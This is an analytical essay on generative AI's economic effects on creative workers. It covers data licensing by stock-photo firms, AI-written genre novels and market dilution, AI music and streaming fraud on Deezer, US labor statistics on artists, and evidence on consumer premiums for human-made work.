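Selling data to AI developers could make up for some of the lost licensing income. Developers want the descriptions attached to pictures as well as the pictures, and *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI* (Wolff, 2025) treats these descriptions as an important part of an image collection's value. Shutterstock sells access to them through a division that also produces custom content for clients. The company reported that its total revenue rose from $935.3 million in 2024 to $989.9 million in 2025, but the division's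 revenue fell by 16 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Shutterstock had also blamed a weak first quarter partly on the timing of data deals, so this income is likely to be uneven.

The amount that reaches artists is harder to find. Shutterstock owed contributors $94 million in royalties at the end of 2025, up from $81 million a year earlier and $55 million at the end of 2023, according to company balance sheets republished on edgar.tools. These are unpaid balances on a single day, not annual payments. They could have grown because contributors earned more, because there were more of them, or because the company paid them later.

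Getty Images (2026), another large image company, reported revenue of $981.3 million for 2025, the highest in its 30-year history. Even so, a large deal with an AI developer may bring each artist very little. If a developer paid $10 million for access to 100 million pictures and the stock company passed on a third of it, a photographer with 1,000 pictures in the collection would receive about $33.

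## Self-published books and streamed music

Goldberg and Lam could see whether a stock image had ever sold, but not how often. Researchers have daily sales figures for self-published novels. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Xinyue Liu, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon used these figures in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* to test whether AI books reduce other books' earnings or mostly go unsold.

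The researchers chose genre fiction, such as romance, crime and fantasy, because its readers come back for familiar kinds of story that AI can easily supply. Most self-published books in the US come out through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing, where listing an e-book costs almost nothing and no editor has to approve it. A major publisher gave the researchers its records of daily sales, prices and sales ranks on Amazon. They drew a random sample of 14,419 books published between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out those with practically no sales, and followed sales until late June 2026.

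The researchers obtained the full text of each book and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram divides a text into passages and labels each one. A book counts as having no AI text if Pangram flags none of its passages, light AI text if it flags up to 25 percent, and substantial AI text if it flags more. None of the books included a disclosure about whether AI had helped write them, so the results describe a market in which buyers usually can't tell whether a book contains AI text.

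### AI's share of new novels

The launch figures in the table cover preorders and the first 90 days on sale.

| | Share of books | Share of launch sales | Share of launch revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% | Share of all sales, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% | about 60% |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% | about 19% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% | about 20% |

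On average, books with substantial AI text earned about half as much at launch as books with none. About 2.7 percent of the books with substantial AI text reached the best-selling 5 percent, compared with 6.2 percent of the books with none.

Their share of sales has grown, though, from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The launch columns show a lower share because they combine books from the whole period, including 2023, when few contained AI text. All these figures cover new genre fiction, almost all of it self-published, so AI's share of all fiction sales is probably much smaller.

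Books with AI text have also reached the top ranks. For each genre and week, Chakrabarty and colleagues listed the 25 books in their sample with the best Amazon sales ranks. By spring 2026, books with light or substantial AI text held about 40 percent of these places. The lists rank only the sampled books, not everything on Amazon, and a place is easier to get in genres with fewer sampled books. The 25 places cover the top 0.6 percent of the roughly 4,200 general romances in the sample, but the top 6 percent of the roughly 450 science fiction and adventure novels.

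### Testing for dilution

The study's best-known evidence of dilution is weak. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of books in the sample that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by 54 percent. But the sample contains only books published since January 2023. Every book in it was new at the start, and many were two or three years old by the end. If books sell best when they are new, revenue per selling book would have fallen even without AI.

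Suppose 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. In the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 books are selling, 13 times as many as in the first, but total revenue is only 3.4 times as high. Quarterly revenue per book has fallen by 74 percent, even though each new book earns as much as earlier books did at the same age.

Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem in a second comparison, which looks at books of the same age. They compared launch revenue per book for books published in 2023 and in 2025, counting only those that sold at least one copy. It fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight when they excluded books with AI text. Weak sales of AI books therefore can't explain the drop in those seven genres.

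The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where average launch revenue for books without AI text rose by 35 percent. AI text reached this genre later and spread less there than in the others, so we would expect the genre to do better if AI books caused the losses elsewhere. But this is only one genre, and it may have become more popular for other reasons. The timing also fits dilution poorly. AI books were already multiplying in 2024, yet average launch revenue rose that year for books with and without AI text, before falling in 2025.

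Goldberg and Lam's marketplace kept brand-name pictures closed to AI, but this study has no equivalent group. No rule change or experiment exposed some genres to AI and protected others, so anything else that reduced spending on new self-published novels between 2023 and 2025 would look like dilution. The same weakness affects a comparison based on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, whose members can read as many of its books as they like. In genres where more books belonged to the service, the sales lead of books without AI text over those with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller. With only eight genres, and the middle ones left out, a few unusual genres could produce that difference.

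The researchers calculated revenue by multiplying copies by price, and the sales records don't separate Kindle Unlimited reading from ordinary purchases. The result may therefore differ from what readers paid, and it is certainly more than authors received, because Amazon takes a commission.

### Errors in detecting AI text

According to Pangram's own tests, it wrongly flags 0.04 percent of human texts and misses 0.14 percent of AI texts. Even errors this rare could matter, because one flagged passage moves a novel out of the group without AI text. If the 0.04 percent rate applied to each passage separately, about 11 percent of entirely human novels with 300 passages would have at least one passage wrongly flagged and be counted as having light AI text. Hardly any would be counted as having substantial AI text, since Pangram would have to wrongly flag a quarter of the book.

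Missed AI text is a bigger problem for the dilution result. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of book reviews, warns that the accuracy of detectors varies sharply with how people produced the text. A thoroughly rewritten AI draft may escape detection. If a tenth of the 2025 books in the "no AI text" group were AI books that earned half as much as the others, they would lower the group's average earnings by 5 percent. Some of the fall since 2023 could come from a growing number of such books.

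In the US, dilution could help decide whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted books without permission, because the fair use defense depends partly on harm to the market for the original works. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) described dilution as a potentially decisive argument but found that the plaintiffs had not backed it with evidence. The US Copyright Office has also endorsed the argument. The launch comparison is the kind of evidence that was missing, though it doesn't prove that AI caused the losses.

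### Three times as many books

A broader study found less harm to authors. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language e-books of all kinds on Amazon. Releases held steady at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and peaked at more than 300,000 in late 2025. Compared with the busiest month of 2022, the busiest month of 2025 had about three times as many new romances, five times as many self-help books and nine times as many travel books.

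Amazon said its own data did not show that much growth but would not share the figures (FlowingData, 2026). Reimers and Waldfogel took their counts from Amazon's search pages, which round large numbers to the nearest 10,000. Still, a tripling fits their results from running Pangram on the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 books. The share with AI text was close to zero through 2022, rose to 30 percent in 2023 and 45 percent in 2024, and passed 60 percent during 2025. If AI accounted for all the growth from 100,000 to 300,000 books a month, the share at the peak would be 67 percent.

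Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for these books, so they used the number of customer ratings, which closely follows sales, and adjusted it for how long each book had been available. Books with AI text received 61 percent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Their star ratings were about 0.2 lower on a five-point scale, and their sales ranks were worse.

Much of the gap comes from who uses AI. In eight narrower categories, such as economics and world history, more than 40 percent of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by earlier authors. Among the earlier authors, the less successful used AI more. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. This may be because AI makes books worse, or because authors tend to use it for books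 they care less about.

The gap is also shrinking. In the same eight categories, AI books received about 89 percent fewer ratings than other books in 2023 and 78 percent fewer in 2025. This looks like the early effect of a tool that lets weaker and newer writers into a market, where most of them sell very little. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised the value readers got from new books, beyond what they paid, by about 7 percent in 2025, which is far from tripling it. The estimate ranges from 3 to 10 percent depending on how readily they assume readers swap one book for another.

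### Authors who were there before

Goldberg and Lam found that many artists who did not use AI left the stock image market. Reimers and Waldfogel found no such crowding out in books. The number and ratings of human-written books stayed about the same, and authors who had been publishing before language models arrived released more books after 2023. In a later version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they report that these authors' output of books without AI text held steady.

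Creative workers' incomes can fall even when their output doesn't. An author who earns less from each novel may write more of them to make up the difference, much as the remaining photographers uploaded more pictures. An author who values writing for its own sake, like Throsby's artists, may keep publishing at a loss.

The two studies still seem to disagree, since one shows human-written novels earning less and the other shows human-written books as popular as ever. This may partly be because Reimers and Waldfogel cover all kinds of e-books, including nonfiction and traditionally published books. Readers of those books may be less willing to switch to an AI book than someone who reads three romances a week.

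The two studies also average differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide total revenue by the number of books, so a few hits can change the average a lot. Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithms of ratings, which gives hits much less weight. Suppose nine books earn $100 each and a tenth earns $10,000. If the tenth book's revenue drops to $7,000, average revenue falls by 28 percent, but the average logarithm falls only as much as if every book had lost 3.5 percent. Both studies could therefore be right if successful human authors lost more than ordinary ones. However, Reimers and Waldfogel found about as many human-written books as before at each level of popularity, including the highest, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

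### The best-selling AI books

Reimers and Waldfogel also found that in categories where releases grew faster, the 200 most popular new books each month were no more popular than before, while books further down the ranking were more popular. AI seems to have added many books with a modest readership and few, if any, bestsellers.

Some AI books have nevertheless done very well. In the genre fiction sample, the 15 top-earning books with substantial AI text each brought in at least $220,000 in their first year, before Amazon's commission. The top earner took in $643,000 from 80,431 copies, or about $8 a copy.

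Output is quite concentrated among the people who make these books. Chakrabarty and colleagues identified 385 author names that had more books with substantial AI text after their first one. The most productive quarter of these names accounted for 60.5 percent of the later books, averaging between four and five times as many per name as the rest. The Gini coefficient was 0.48. These figures probably understate the concentration, because one person can write under several names.

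Of the 385 names, 287 published more books a month after their first AI book than before it. This doesn't show a general boost to productivity, because the 385 are by definition the ones who kept publishing. Among all 824 names the researchers followed, only 311, or 38 percent, increased their output. Some had no earlier books in the data, so any later book counted as an increase.

Authors can make money from AI without publishing a great many books, and may even make more that way. The highest-earning name took in $1.7 million in a year from eight books with substantial AI text, an average of more than $200,000 each. By contrast, an author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of at most 250 per novel. The difference suggests that AI books, like other books, depend on hits. Chakrabarty and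 colleagues speculate that a pen name can build its own following, with AI helping to satisfy fans who don't want to wait for the next book. Adler's account of stardom allows for this, because readers can talk about a popular author with their friends without knowing who or what wrote the books.

The best-selling AI books also share more of their wording with earlier books than those without AI text. The researchers looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge collection of web pages. Such phrases made up 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 38 percent in the 50 top-earning books without any, and 19 percent in a group of novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. Genre readers may like familiar language, and the measure can't show that an AI book copied from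 any particular novel.

The share of books without AI text that kept their top-25 place from one quarter to the next fell to about 28 percent, then recovered unevenly to about 62 percent. The early fall is probably a product of the sample's growth. At the end of March 2023, the sample had only about 375 books, perhaps a dozen of them science fiction, so every science fiction book was in the "top 25," and many were bound to lose their places as the sample grew. The recovery came while AI's share of sales was still rising, so established human books weren't losing their places at an increasing rate. New books did face tougher competition, and by the end of the period, 31 percent of the books entering the top 25 contained substantial AI text.

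None of this shows whether income from novels has become more concentrated. To find out, we would need to know the share of all authors' revenue that went to the top 1 percent before and after AI, with each author's pen names combined.

### Ninety thousand songs a day

Music services have received even more AI-generated work, but listeners have mostly ignored it so far. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). They make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, when Deezer received about 30,000 a day, their share of streams was about 0.5 percent, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*.

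Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, for example because someone had programmed bots to play the tracks repeatedly and collect royalties. Wendel describes fraud as the main reason people upload AI tracks. AI makes the fraud easier because a fraudster can generate thousands of tracks and spread the plays over them. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) says the company will remove AI tracks used for fraud, along with those that nobody has played for at least six months.

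Poor sound quality probably isn't the main reason for the low share, since 97 percent of people in a 2025 test commissioned by Deezer couldn't distinguish two AI songs from a human one. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners rarely come across them by accident. AI tracks may have a larger share on services that don't do this. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. But one track among several hundred may account for very little listening.

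AI's 20 percent share of book sales and its 1 to 3 percent share of music streams are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AI has done ten times better in books than in music. The book figure covers only titles published since 2023, while Deezer's listeners can choose from decades of recordings. It also includes novels that are only partly AI-written, whereas Deezer counts only fully AI-generated tracks. A fair comparison would require AI's share of the streams of recent songs.

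### How a shared pool spreads the loss

When a streaming service divides a fixed pool of money by plays, as in the earlier example of 900 AI songs, the source of the AI plays determines who loses money. Suppose the pool is $1,000 and there are 1,000 plays, so each earns $1. If real listeners replace 100 plays of human songs with AI songs, each play still earns $1. The musicians who lost those plays lose $100 in total, and the others lose nothing. If bots instead add 100 plays of AI songs, the total rises to 1,100 and each play earns only 91 cents. Every musician then loses 9 percent, even if their fans listen as much as before. As WIPO points out, any money that fraudsters take leaves less for artists, labels and publishers.

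Fraud of this kind doesn't change the top share, but real listeners who choose AI music may change it. If they use AI mainly for background music, for instance, musicians who make background music would bear the losses.

Deezer says it excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments. If 85 percent of AI streams are still fraudulent and Deezer catches all of those, the remaining AI streams make up about 0.15 to 0.5 percent of the streams that earn money. A musician who used to receive $1,000 a year from Deezer would then lose at most about $5, if the loss were spread evenly. If Deezer caught none of the fraud, the musician would lose $10 to $30. Even that is far below a forecast, cited by Deezer, in which the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, estimated that almost a quarter of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028.

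Kindle Unlimited provides better evidence on actual payouts. When Amazon began paying authors by the page in 2015, it said it would set the size of a fund each month and divide it according to each author's share of all pages read, BroadwayWorld reported. A page counts only the first time a reader reads it. Written Word Media's *KDP Global Fund Payouts* lists the size of the fund and the US pay per page up to June 2025. The table shows monthly averages for the first half of each year. The last column estimates the number of pages read by dividing the fund by the US rate. The estimate is rough because rates differ by country.

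| First half of | Monthly fund | Pay per page | Pages read per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $41.9 million | 0.446 cents | 9.4 billion |
| 2023 | $46.4 million | 0.416 cents | 11.1 billion |
| 2024 | $51.8 million | 0.424 cents | 12.2 billion |
| 2025 | $56.7 million | 0.428 cents | 13.3 billion |

Pay per page fell by 4 percent between 2022 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. The whole decline happened by early 2023, when AI books were still rare, and the rate has risen slightly since then. Amazon added enough money to the fund to keep up with the growth in reading, so AI books didn't noticeably reduce what authors earned per page. Streaming services whose pools depend on subscription income may not be able to do the same.

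The rate could have fallen after June 2025, as releases climbed to their peak. Even if the rate holds steady, an author who loses readers earns less. A 300-page novel that 1,000 subscribers finished would have earned about $1,340 in early 2022 and $1,280 in early 2025. If 300 of those subscribers had read an AI novel instead, the 2025 figure would have been about $900.

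## Artists' pay and jobs in US national data

National surveys show much less damage than data from freelance sites, stock libraries and bookstores, which each cover one part of the market for creative work. The surveys cover many more kinds of work, including salaried jobs. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses them to compare US artists' pay and employment before and after ChatGPT's release. The *Journal of Cultural Economics* published it in 2026.

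Makridis compared artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Composers, for example, are more exposed than dancers because language models can help with far more of a composer's work. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis's summary for the polling company Gallup, reports that earnings in payroll data from 2017 to 2024 followed similar paths in both groups. The estimated effect of exposure was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some highly exposed occupations had weaker employment growth in 2023, but the difference was modest and appeared in only some versions of the analysis.

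Makridis also used the American Community Survey, which includes freelancers because the Census Bureau surveys households. Artists in more exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but the gain faded somewhat in 2024. Their working hours rose more clearly from 2022 and stayed higher through 2024.

These results make a broad collapse in artists' measured wages by 2024 unlikely. They don't rule out a smaller fall, or a large one that affected only freelancers, beginners or illustrators.

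### What the exposure scores capture

Music directors and composers have an exposure score of about 0.70, and special effects artists and animators about 0.54. Art directors, producers, directors and disc jockeys score close to 0.50. Craft artists and choreographers score just under 0.30, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

The method behind these scores comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which rated more than 19,000 work tasks from a US database of occupations. A task is directly exposed if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. It is indirectly exposed if the same time saving would require extra software, such as an image generator. The main version of the score gives indirectly exposed tasks half weight.

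Suppose an illustrator has ten equally important tasks. ChatGPT could halve the time needed for two of them, and an image generator could do the same for another six. The illustrator's score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, even though AI could halve the time for eight of the ten tasks. An occupation exposed only through image generators can't score above 0.5, so it ranks below composers even if AI can speed up all its tasks. If image generators hurt occupations in the middle of the ranking while composers did well, a comparison of high-scoring and low-scoring occupations could show almost no effect.

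The requirement of equal quality also means that a task may count as unexposed even when professionals lose work to AI. Vu and Laghaei (2026) argue in *The Art in Artificial Intelligence*, a report on Canada's creative workers, that the main threat comes from people outside the creative sector who make their own pictures and text. Those people often accept imperfect work when mistakes have few consequences. For example, a café owner may be happy with an AI-made menu that no designer would call equal to professional work, and a designer loses the job.

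Vu and Laghaei also score occupations on complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to assist workers rather than replace parts of their work. They conclude that complementarity is relatively high in the creative sector, but about 42 percent of creative workers were in high-complementarity occupations, compared with 41 percent of the whole Canadian workforce. Among workers with high exposure to AI, the share was lower in the creative sector, at 41 percent compared with 48 percent. The employment figures come from the 2021 census, so they don't measure AI's later effect on pay.

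### Three years of surveys in one estimate

Makridis's payroll data come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, which leaves out the self-employed. The bureau combines six surveys taken over three years to get reliable figures for small occupations, and it warns that sudden changes therefore show up only gradually.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics based its May 2023 estimates on surveys from November 2020 to May 2023, and only the last of them came after ChatGPT's release. Half of the surveys behind the May 2024 estimates, the last ones Makridis used, also predated the release. The table shows how these older surveys would hide a fall in wages if the bureau weighted every survey equally. In the first case, wages drop by 12 percent as soon as ChatGPT appears. In the second, they fall by 2 percent of their original level every six months, starting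 in May 2023.

| Estimates for | Surveys after ChatGPT's release | Sudden fall, actual | Sudden fall, as published | Gradual fall, actual | Gradual fall, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1 of 6 | 12% | 2% | 2% | 0.3% |
| May 2024 | 3 of 6 | 12% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| May 2025 | 5 of 6 | 12% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The pandemic also makes the comparison harder. The artists least exposed to AI include dancers and actors, many of whom lost their work when theaters closed. The 2023 estimates dropped the May 2020 survey and added the first survey taken after ChatGPT's release. Dancers' employment could therefore seem to recover that year, and employment growth among composers and animators could look weak by comparison even if AI had no effect on them.

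The payroll series also records pay rates rather than yearly incomes. For entertainers who are paid by the hour and don't work full time all year, employers report only the hourly wage. If a studio musician gets half as many sessions at the same rate, their income falls by half, but the wage in the data stays the same.

### How large a loss could go unnoticed

Makridis found slightly higher growth in earnings, but "the standard errors were high," according to *Post-ChatGPT*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business. High standard errors mean that an estimate could vary considerably by chance.

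Suppose raising exposure from 0 to 1 appears to increase pay by 2 percent, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. The confidence interval then runs from a loss of about 10 percent to a gain of about 14 percent. Composers' and dancers' exposure scores differ by 0.66, so the estimate would be consistent with composers losing almost 7 percent relative to dancers. If this were the payroll estimate for May 2024, half the surveys would predate ChatGPT, so the actual loss could be about 13 percent. A sudden loss of 50 percent would appear as a loss of about 25 percent, which is far outside the interval.

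Large losses on freelance platforms could easily go unnoticed in national data. If the artists in an occupation get 5 percent of their income from these sites and that part falls by 30 percent, their total income falls by only 1.5 percent. The payroll series excludes self-employed artists, so it would not show even this small drop in their income. The household survey includes them, but it adds up earnings from all their jobs, which can hide a fall in creative income.

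The two kinds of evidence also cover different people. The occupations Makridis gives as examples don't include writing or translation, where workers lost much of their platform work. Employers often find it easier to stop hiring freelancers than to cut staff pay, so a publisher's in-house designers may earn as much as before while its freelance illustrators lose commissions.

Studies of the whole US workforce differ on whether AI raises or lowers earnings. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in more exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), from the investment company Apollo, estimates that AI costs 5.8 million workers in highly exposed occupations $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. The results may differ partly because Apollo measures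 exposure by how people use AI, while scores like Makridis's measure what AI could do.

### When low earners leave

Average pay can also hold up because the people who lost the most are no longer in the average. Suppose a fraction x of an occupation's workers leave, and they earned k times the average wage. If nobody else's pay changes, the average among those who remain is

(1 − kx)/(1 − x)

times its old level. If 10 percent of workers leave and they earned 40 percent of the average, x is 0.1 and k is 0.4, so average pay rises by 6.7 percent. Everyone who stayed could therefore take a pay cut of about 6 percent without any fall in the published average.

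If only 3 percent leave, by the same calculation their departure hides a pay cut of just under 2 percent. Since Makridis found only modest differences in employment, departures could have hidden a small drop in employees' pay but probably not a collapse. Total employment is an imperfect measure of departures, though, because it can stay level while new workers replace those who leave.

Departures could matter more among freelancers. The American Community Survey assigns people to the occupation in which they work the most hours, so someone who spends 25 hours a week drawing and 15 working in a café counts as an illustrator. If commissions fall sharply and those hours are reversed, the survey counts that person as a café worker. The average income of those still counted as illustrators may then rise, even though the person who left the category has lost much of their creative income.

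Changes in the highest incomes are also hard to see. Employers report most wages to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 12 bands, and in its May 2020 survey the top band started at $115 an hour, or $239,200 a year. A staff composer whose salary rose from $300,000 to $3 million would have stayed in the same band. The survey also leaves out royalties from copies of an artist's work, an important source of superstar incomes, because they aren't wages. Makridis's results therefore can't show whether income has become more concentrated.

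Pay bands can also hide losses lower down the scale. In the same survey, one band ran from $25.50 to $32.74 an hour, so a designer whose pay fell from $32 to $26 would lose 19 percent and stay in the same band. This matters less for a large occupation, where some other workers' pay will cross a boundary.

To measure the share of income going to the top 1 percent, researchers would need individual records, such as tax returns, that follow the same artists from before 2022. Tax returns would still mix creative income with other self-employment income. Germany's insurance records for artists avoid that problem, but the figures Cuntz collected end in 2017. If the later records showed a stable average but even fewer beginners, the average would be a poor measure of AI's effect on the profession.

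### AI for ideas, and longer hours

Makridis used Gallup's workforce surveys from 2023 to 2025 to study artists' use of AI. About one in four artists said they used it frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. That share of artists is far higher than in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, which covered only visual artists and may have attracted opponents of AI.

Artists were more likely than other workers to use AI to generate ideas and explore creative directions. They also used it to do small routine tasks, gather information and work with others. Makridis concludes that AI is mainly changing the early stages of creative work. These artists may be getting ideas from AI and leaving the final work to people, like the British clients who sent illustrators AI-made pictures with their briefs.

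If only a quarter of artists use AI frequently, even useful tools would have a small effect on average pay. For example, if frequent users earned 4 percent more because of AI, average pay would rise by 1 percent, which is too little to detect when standard errors are large. But AI can also hurt artists who never use it, since clients can use it instead of hiring them.

Makridis also compared the same people's answers as their use of AI changed. On average, starting to use it made little difference to job satisfaction or burnout, though the results varied among artists.

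The increase in hours could mean that exposed artists found more work or that clients expected more drafts for the same fee. An artist who earns $40,000 for 1,600 hours makes $25 an hour. If hours rise by 5 percent and income doesn't change, hourly pay falls to $23.81, a loss of almost 5 percent that a comparison of yearly earnings wouldn't show. But the increase began in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so something else probably started it.

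### Other countries and later years

Data from other countries so far add little about AI's effects on artists' pay. In the Statistics Canada article *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence across selected cultural industries in Canada*, Mehdi, Allen and colleagues (2026) note the lack of information on how AI may affect workers in these industries. They measure potential exposure rather than changes in pay or employment.

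In *La Bohème?*, Laliotis and Makridis used European labor force data from 2009 to 2023 and found that artists ranked about 0.46 wage deciles below other salaried workers. A wage decile is one-tenth of all workers ranked by pay, so artists were almost half a decile lower. This gap covers the whole period, most of which came before generative AI, so it can't show whether AI made artists' position worse.

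More recent US employment data are much bleaker than Makridis's results. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, Politano (2026) reports that creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including about 50,000 in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Politano found only two earlier periods of similar job losses in media, both during recessions.

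The figures differ partly because they count different workers. Industry totals include a film studio's accountants and electricians but leave out a graphic designer who works for a bank, while Makridis counts artists by occupation, wherever they work. The figures also cover different periods. Politano's run into the summer of 2026, and losses had accelerated in the months before.

Politano acknowledges that it is extremely difficult to tell how many of these losses AI caused. Newspapers and magazines had been cutting jobs for decades, Hollywood companies were merging and moving production abroad, and audiences were turning to social media. The losses in graphic design and streaming are more suggestive of an effect from AI, because employment there had been fairly steady beforehand.

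Politano suggests that the clearest sign of AI's influence may be that every digital part of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment keeps growing. We would expect this pattern if AI competed with work that people can buy as a file. But in-person entertainment also had the furthest to recover after the pandemic, and streaming had grown while people were stuck at home, so some of the divergence would probably have happened without AI.

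The payroll series will soon provide a better test. Five of the six surveys behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest published estimates, for May 2025, came after ChatGPT's release. The May 2026 estimates will be the first based entirely on surveys from after the release.

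## Live performance and work valued because a person made it

In the employment figures Politano collected, in-person entertainment kept adding jobs while the digital arts lost them. Some economists expect a similar shift across the whole economy. They argue that as AI makes most goods cheap, people will spend the savings on things only other people can supply. Cost disease would then benefit artists, because audiences could afford the rising price of concerts.

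The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), calls this human part of the economy the relational sector. It includes nursing, teaching and hospitality as well as the arts. One of Imas's examples is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Imas predicts that spending on human work will remain substantial, but doesn't claim that workers' total share of income will rise. The prediction assumes that for some goods the human maker is part of what people are buying, that demand for those goods grows faster than income, and that AI can't supply them.

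Even a mild taste for human work could have large effects. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Philip Trammell, illustrates this with a person whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods the person has and L the amount of human work, such as musical performances. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1. But K can grow without limit, while the number of people fixes L. Prices follow the value of one more unit, which is 10e⁻ᴷ for machine-made goods and e⁻ᴸ for human work. If L is 1, human work receives 9 percent of all spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. By then people own so much that another gadget is worth almost nothing to them. Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because inventors keep finding new things for people to want.

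### What people pay for a human maker

In a survey described in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, telling readers about AI's role in creative writing lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2 percent across 16 experiments with 27,000 people. The researchers tried humanizing the AI and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the penalty.

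Neither result measures what people would actually pay. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read the first part of a story by GPT-4. Half knew that AI had written it, and the rest believed it was by the author Jason Brown. The readers then decided how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. The AI label clearly but modestly lowered their ratings, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it lowered their offers by only 0.2 cents, or about 1 percent. Even the 37 percent of readers who said they valued human writing more offered about the same amount under either label.

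The contrast between ratings and payments may be smaller than it looks. Readers whose ratings were one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average, so the drop in ratings should have reduced offers for the AI story by only about 1.3 cents. Judging by the reported p-value, the experiment wasn't precise enough to rule out a reduction of that size.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) created a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Some designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and others only bought them. Buyers in the first study offered an average of 37 cents for a minute or more with a human-designed game and 47 cents for one that AI had designed alone. They also offered less for games by professionals in creative industries than for the AI's. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for AI games when they didn't know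 who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling buyers that a human designer would receive their money made no difference.

That is weak support for a human premium but doesn't rule one out. The difference between the two leads has a margin of error of about 6 cents, so the label could have been worth up to 7 cents, almost a fifth of the price of a human game. The human designers also relied on AI to write the code, which gave buyers who value handwork little to pay extra for. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure they apply to superstar markets such as music and books.

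Evidence from music gives the hopeful forecast more support. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, found that listeners liked AI songs better than human ones, but became less willing to pay for them after learning that AI had made them. The drop came mainly from pop listeners. The working paper, *When Music is Made by AI*, reports 1,248 participants, all German-speaking. In a smaller experiment with electronic dance music, the AI label had no negative effect. Pop fans may care more about the singer as a person, as Adler's account of stardom would suggest.

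A human maker also seems to matter more when there is only one copy of a work. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to that of an AI-made one. Bidders seemed to feel that AI work could always be reproduced, even when only one copy existed. This favors painters and live performers over people who sell e-books, stock images or recordings, whose income depends on making copies.

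### Richer audiences and fuller lives

Imas's evidence that demand will grow is partly historical. The economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimate that rising incomes account for more than three-quarters of the shift in spending from farm goods to manufactured goods and then services, and that changes in relative prices account for the rest. Rich households today also devote more of their spending to human services. In a 2022 US survey, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was larger for in-person dining, education and entertainment.

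Trammell replied in a comment on Imas's essay that comparing rich and poor people in the same year leaves out the effect of new inventions. The rich have spent more than the poor on performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would eventually earn nearly all the country's income, because people would tire of more horses, cheese and yurts. The prediction would have been wrong because people bought new goods, such as cars and smartphones, as they grew richer.

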